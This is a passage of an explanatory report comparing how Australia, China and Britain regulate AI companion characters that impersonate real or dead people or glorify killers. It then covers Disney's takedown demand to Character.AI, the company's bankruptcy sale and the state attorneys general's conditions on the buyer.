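The codes do not deal with impersonation, but Australia has a separate complaints scheme. eSafety can order the removal of material used to bully a child or seriously abuse an adult, and of intimate images shared without consent. If Ellen Marsh lived in Sydney, she would have to show that the man who made her character probably intended to cause her serious harm, and that the character was menacing, harassing or offensive. A character that only apologised for turning him down might not meet that test. A sexual image of her would be a much easier case. The scheme covers only living people, so it would not help parents who found a character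 of their murdered daughter.

### The notices to four companion companies

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chub AI, Chai and Nomi asking how each was meeting the Basic Online Safety Expectations, the Australian government's statement of what online services should do to keep people safe. eSafety cannot fine a company for falling short of the expectations, but it can seek penalties from one that does not answer a notice (Gordon and Levitan, 2025, *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*).

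The answers include worldwide figures on user reports. Between July and September 2025, Character.AI confirmed breaches of its terms in 3,164 reports about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and abuse, and 642 about self-harm, according to eSafety. There are no matching figures for impersonation or violent characters because eSafety did not ask for them in its notices. A regulator with the power to demand such numbers could easily find out how often families complain and how long they wait.

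The notices produced changes within months. eSafety reports that Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and that Nomi promised better ones. Chai replaced free chat with a subscription. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. eSafety welcomed these moves and did not report fining any of the four.

A rule for children can also take lawful material away from adults. When Chub AI withdrew from Australia, adults who used the site for fantasy stories lost access to them. eSafety can fairly reply that the company chose to leave instead of hiring moderators. Australians kept the character cards they had already downloaded.

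Letting companies write their own rules is also open to question, because they are likely to draft codes requiring measures that large companies already have. eSafety can refuse to register a weak code and write a binding standard instead, as it did for some services in the older group of codes. Vagueness is a more lasting problem, because film classifiers can judge the impact of a finished film, while a chatbot writes a different scene for every user.

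### China's rules on human-like services

On 10 April 2026, five Chinese government bodies published interim measures on human-like AI services, effective 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools, and probably don't apply to providers outside China.

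Article 8 of the measures forbids companies to generate content that spreads violence, incites crime, or promotes terrorism or extremism. A separate clause bans content that encourages or glorifies suicide or self-harm. Companies must also avoid anything that might lead users under 18 to imitate unsafe behaviour. The measures do not define "spreading violence", so it is unclear whether the Klebold boyfriend chatbot is illegal for adults, though a cautious company would remove it. It is illegal for minors because Article 14 bans all virtual partners for them.

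The same article also bans content that insults or defames others or infringes their legitimate rights. China's Civil Code protects a person's name, image and reputation, whether or not they have commercial value, and lets a dead person's spouse, children or parents sue over misuse of any of the three. If Jennifer Crecente had lived in China, her father would have had a claim over her name and photograph that he would not have had in Texas or Britain.

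The Beijing Internet Court has applied these rights to a companion app whose users had made AI companions of a well-known man, using his name and pictures. The court held the company liable because the company had designed the app to encourage and organise this, and so was more than a neutral host. The Supreme People's Court publicised the ruling as a model case in 2022.

The measures also require companies to set up a complaints process with stated deadlines and to report the outcome. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, shows that the process must be open to the public as well as to users. Drew Crecente, who was not a user, needed such a process but got only an automated reply.

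China's draft rules of December 2025 would have banned companies from simulating the relatives or acquaintances of elderly users, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*. The final text omits this ban and requires companies only to give older users guidance, prominent warnings and prompt help. This was a sensible change. The ban would have protected some people from fraudsters who imitate a grandson, but it would also have stopped a widow from talking to a chatbot of her husband.

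By contrast, companies may not offer minors virtual family members at all, so a 15-year-old could not use a chatbot of her dead mother even if her father agreed and her mother had recorded material for it.

China may soon add rules on consent. In April 2026 its internet regulator published a separate draft on "digital humans", which would require a person's specific consent before anyone used their sensitive personal data to model them, according to Huanqiu's *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务*. The consultation closed on 6 May, and the draft was not final in July. According to Tang (2026), *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*, the draft defines a digital human as a virtual figure that simulates human appearance. A text-only character would probably fall outside that definition, much as it would fall outside the NO FAKES Act.

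### Checks, penalties and state control in China

A Chinese company must assess the safety of its service before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It sends the results to the provincial internet regulator. App stores must check that the company has done this and refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

If no other law sets a penalty, Chinese regulators start with a warning and an order to fix the problem. They can fine a company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses or commits a serious violation. If the violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $30,000. A large company could easily afford these fines and would fear suspension more, since regulators can stop it from registering new users or close the service.

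Article 8 also forbids content that incites subversion, spreads rumours, goes against "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for challenges to its account of history. These terms are broad enough to rule out a satirical character of a Chinese leader. They could also rule out a character based on a student killed in Tiananmen Square in 1989 that describes what happened, so the protection for the dead is least dependable for people killed by the state.

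The regulator's stated aims are less political. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) reports an official's explanation that the measures promote sound development and regulated use amid growing concern about security and emotional dependence. Other Chinese laws already restricted political speech online, but the restrictions can still do harm in private conversations, where people may say things they would never post.

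The Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the measures on narrower grounds in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They argue that the definitions need work, that the measures leave unclear which companies have the duties, and that the way the measures identify vulnerable people is too crude. They would give direct and indirect providers different obligations, and consider users' mental condition as well as their age. The first proposal would help with a service like JanitorAI, where one company lists the character and another may supply the model. The second could protect a deluded adult like Chail, but the company would have to collect or infer facts about its users' mental health.

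### Duty-based and content-based rules

| | Britain | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Platforms where users share characters; standalone chatbots if ministers extend the Act | Companion services, with or without sharing; app stores | Companion services and app stores |
| Before or after harm | Risk assessment first, removal once the platform finds illegal content | Safeguards first, removal orders after complaints | Safety assessment before launch, complaints process afterwards |
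| Adults or children | Illegal content for everyone, other harmful content for children | Unlawful material for everyone, high-impact violence for children | Everyone, with stricter rules for minors |
| Proof needed | Reasonable grounds to infer a crime, or a listed type of content harmful to children | Material that fits a classification category | Forbidden content; proof of harm only for the highest fines |

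Duty-based rules concern the company's precautions, such as whether it assessed a risk and hired enough moderators, while content-based rules concern the character itself. All three countries use both, but Britain and Australia rely more on duties, and China has the longest list of forbidden content.

Platform duties avoid much of the argument over whether characters based on mass killers cause violence, because Ofcom can fine a company for failing to assess a risk without proving that a character led to an attack. Duties can also cover characters that nobody has thought of yet. But a platform with good precautions can still miss a character based on a dead girl. Her parents then have no right to have it removed, and the company may not have broken any rule.

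A ban on specific content gives those parents a clearer answer, but someone has to define what is forbidden, and governments can add to the list. Britain's terrorism law is fairly carefully drawn, covering only praise that people would take as a call to copy the attack. A ban on "spreading violence" could cover almost anything from a threat to a detective story.

To address impersonation, Britain and Australia could adopt China's public complaints process without its political bans, and require platforms to report how many complaints they receive and uphold. Ofcom and eSafety would not have to decide which portrayals of the dead are acceptable. The British and Australian rules on glorification are weak in a different way, because they are strictest about killers with a political cause, whereas most of the shooter characters that Graphika found seemed to be made for erotic role-play.

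## Disney's takedown demand and the sale of Character.AI

In September 2025 the Walt Disney Company demanded that Character.AI stop hosting its fictional characters, and Character.AI removed them within about a week. Disney had legal rights that the parents of a dead teenager lack. A year later Character.AI went bankrupt, and its rules on characters may soon pass to a buyer with no clear duty to keep them.

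### Disney's letter

Disney's letter covered characters from its classic films, Pixar, *Star Wars* and Marvel, according to *Scoop* (2025) by Axios, which obtained a copy. Disney relied on copyright and on the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. It accused Character.AI of choosing to "systematically reproduce, monetize, and exploit" its characters without permission. It also cited the test that ParentsTogether Action had published that month, in which characters groomed accounts registered to children. Disney said such chatbots damaged its reputation.

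By 30 September the company said it had removed the characters. Its spokesperson said that users make all of them, but added, "It's always up to rightsholders to decide how people may interact with their IP." In principle, real people had a similar say, because the terms of service banned impersonation. But the spokesperson also offered rights holders a business partnership, with tools to create "revenue-generating experiences" on the platform, and the company had little to gain from a similar partnership with a bereaved family.

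The removal was incomplete. Characters of Hannah Montana and Percy Jackson were still on the site in early October, according to Synnistry's *What Disney's Cease and Desist Means for Character.AI*. Miley Cyrus played Hannah Montana, a fictional pop star, so a chatbot with the character's picture also uses Cyrus's face. Cyrus could complain about that even if Disney complained only about the use of the role.

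### Why a studio has a stronger claim than a parent

American copyright law protects distinctive fictional characters as well as the films they appear in. The owner does not have to prove that a copy deceived or upset anyone. If the owner registered the copyright in time, a court can award $750 to $30,000 per work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Section 230 is no defence against federal intellectual property claims, including copyright.

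The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives platforms a separate defence. A service that stores users' uploads can avoid paying damages for uploads that infringe copyright if it meets several conditions, including removing the material promptly after a valid notice. A platform that ignores the notice loses this protection, so deleting the material is usually the cheapest response. The protection may not cover replies generated by the platform's own model, which gave Character.AI another reason to comply with Disney's demand.

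Disney was not certain to win in court. Herrera (2026), in *Infringement Through Imitation*, says it is unclear whether the law requires platforms to remove such chatbots. She concludes that the chatbots most likely infringe copyright and that platforms should be liable instead of users, because platforms generate, distribute and control the characters. Some of the chatbots would count as parody, which copyright law often permits, but Character.AI would have had to risk an expensive lawsuit to find out which ones.

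Trademark law suited Disney's complaint about its reputation. The Lanham Act forbids uses that confuse people about who made or endorsed a product, and it lets the owner of a famous mark object to uses that tarnish the mark. A sexual chatbot of a Pixar character could lead people to think Disney made or endorsed it, and could also tarnish Disney's marks.

Megan Garcia had no comparable right when she found characters of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He was not a creative work or a brand, and no statute set damages the company would owe her for each character. Fortune (2025) reported that three of the characters were gone but that a fourth, called "Sewell" and bearing his picture, was still up at publication. Garcia had to rely on the company's terms, although the owner of *Game of Thrones* could have demanded the removal of the Daenerys Targaryen character her son had talked to for months.

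Character.AI sometimes responded quickly to individuals too. It deleted the Jennifer Crecente character on the day her father found it, after her uncle posted about it on X. But Disney's single letter covered several film franchises, and Character.AI had good reason to believe Disney would carry out its threat.

Copyright can sometimes help a parent too. Whoever takes a photograph usually owns the copyright, so a mother who took the picture on a character's profile can send the same kind of takedown notice as a studio. That would remove the picture but leave the name and the text, and the creator could upload another photograph. She could not use this method for a yearbook portrait unless the photographer or the school had transferred the copyright to the family.

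### The bankruptcy and the auction

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganises or sells its business. The company proposed to sell substantially all its assets "free and clear" of other people's claims, according to a court-approved notice reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

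The chief executive blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company's banker said that lawsuits and regulatory trouble had put buyers off. The 28 potential buyers produced one unusable offer, according to Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026). But the company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Those losses would have threatened the company even without the families' lawsuits.

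Disney made the opening bid for part of Character.AI's assets. It offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property, and for some of the company's legal claims. The deal does not include the app or users' chats.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the opening bid for the app, offering $10 million. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the company was incorporated on 13 November, the day before Character.AI named it as the bidder. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Judge Brendan Shannon required it to disclose that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

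On 2 December Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney had won its licence for $20 million. If the Smirks and Pangs deal falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform. The judge must still approve both sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

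### The attorneys general's nine conditions

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia sent the court a 28-page notice setting out what they expected of any buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, counts nine conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes them:

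1. Age checks that do not rely only on the birth date a user enters.
2. Restrictions on minors' open-ended chats.
3. Removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers.
4. Safeguards for users in crisis.
5. A privacy programme.
6. Advertising opt-outs that work across a user's devices.
7. No training of models on chats beyond what users and parents validly agreed to.
8. A chance for all users to delete their data before a sale.
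9. An end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human.

As reported, none of these nine conditions concerns characters of real private people or of killers. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions celebrity characters only in describing what the platform offers. A buyer could meet all the conditions and still host the Ellen Marsh character or offer adults a romantic version of Dylan Klebold.

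The omission is understandable because several of the states began investigating after Garcia's lawsuit over what chatbots had said to a child who used the app. Consumer protection law also deals mainly with customers, and Ellen Marsh is not a customer. The condition on false professionals resembles Pennsylvania's action over a character that posed as a doctor, but the states had no similar case about a stolen identity to build on.

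The dispute has since centred on data. In a filing on 20 November, the states asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). By then the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Jones adds that nobody has established whether Sewell Setzer's chats remain in the company's training data.

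Character.AI has promised not to transfer under-18s' accounts or associated data. The promise protects only users the company knows are under 18. The states argue that Character.AI lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025 and so probably recorded many children as adults.

The promise could also affect characters of real people, since the Setzer characters came from accounts registered to minors. If a published character counts as data associated with its creator's account, the sale would exclude every character made on a minor's account, possibly including some of killers. The company did not say in its announcement whether published characters count as such data.

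### Voluntary safeguards under a new owner

Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended chat, but the attorneys general warned the court that this restriction was voluntary and that a buyer could drop it at any time, Bot Mutiny reported. Its ban on impersonation and its blocklists are also voluntary, and a buyer could drop them too. A new owner could delete the blocklists immediately without asking Garcia or Drew Crecente, who might not find out until another character appeared.

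Safeguards can also lapse without anyone deciding to drop them. Harrison Dupré reports that Disney has said it will hire most of Character.AI's workforce. If the moderators are among those who leave, Smirks and Pangs will inherit a rule against impersonation but have few people who know how to enforce it.

A buyer has reasons to keep some safeguards. App stores can remove an app that causes a scandal, and families can sue the new owner over harm that occurs after the sale. But those pressures are strongest where children use the product, and they did not keep characters based on killers off the site under the old owner, even after years of press coverage. A new owner could also tighten the rules without anyone's approval, for example by adopting JanitorAI's ban on true crime.

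So far the buyer's public commitment on safety is very general. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company describes Smirks and Pangs as committed to "maintaining the high safety and privacy standards that Character.ai has upheld". The announcement does not specify any safeguards, the number of moderators or how long the commitment will last. Characters of mass killers were still on the site in March 2026, so maintaining the existing standards would not remove them. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but would struggle to prove that a company had broken one this vague.

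Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that Character.AI made promises about users' consent and age checks in the contract signed in November, but that these expire when the sale closes. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after that. The contract was for the original $10 million offer, and the parties may have changed its terms when the price rose.

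### How a court or the states could bind the buyer

**A condition of the sale** would be the most direct method. Judge Shannon could approve the sale only if the buyer accepts specified safeguards, and write them into the order. The November contract requires that the order impose only obligations the buyer has agreed to. That clause does not bind the judge, but it could let Smirks and Pangs withdraw if he added others.

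The sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe is a precedent. Several states agreed not to oppose it once the buyer had accepted safeguards, including a permanent right for customers to delete their genetic data, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The sale closed in July 2025. The states were protecting the company's own customers. A condition for people who appear as characters would have to extend beyond customers, because many of these people have never had an account.

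Bidding for the platform rose from $10 million to more than $32 million while the states were publicly opposing the sale. Requiring a buyer to answer complaints from bereaved relatives would probably cost it far less than that increase. Creditors can still object that conditions lower the price, and they had some reason to worry because there were few early buyers.

**A settlement** could achieve the same result. The states had negotiated with Character.AI before the bankruptcy but "could not reach agreement", according to Bot Mutiny. They could now negotiate with Smirks and Pangs, which has a reason to settle because its November contract set a 31 December deadline for completing the purchase. Smirks and Pangs would have to sign the settlement itself, because in a sale free and clear of claims, a buyer generally takes on only the old company's obligations that it agrees to assume. If Character.AI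 had promised Garcia to keep blocking her son's name, for example, she would want Smirks and Pangs to assume that promise in writing.

**A court order in an enforcement case** would take longer. Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026, and if the state wins, the judge could order changes to the service. Bankruptcy does not generally stop such a case, but it does stop the state from collecting fines, according to conference slides from the American Bankruptcy Institute (2022). Courts have sometimes enforced orders against buyers who knew about them when taking over a business. Smirks and Pangs could argue that it bought the platform free of such claims, so Kentucky might have to sue it separately over its own conduct. The sale cannot protect the buyer from liability for breaking the law afterwards.

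All three methods would work better against impersonation than against glorification. A state could ask the buyer to keep its records of removed characters, to answer complaints from non-users by a deadline, and to get consent before publishing a private person's name and photograph. These duties would not depend on what a character says about anyone. If officials demanded the removal of every character that portrays a killer admiringly as a condition of dropping their objection, the buyer could argue that they were using their power to suppress lawful speech. The buyer could still agree voluntarily to remove those characters, and that promise would be harder to withdraw if it were in a written agreement with victims' families rather than in community guidelines.
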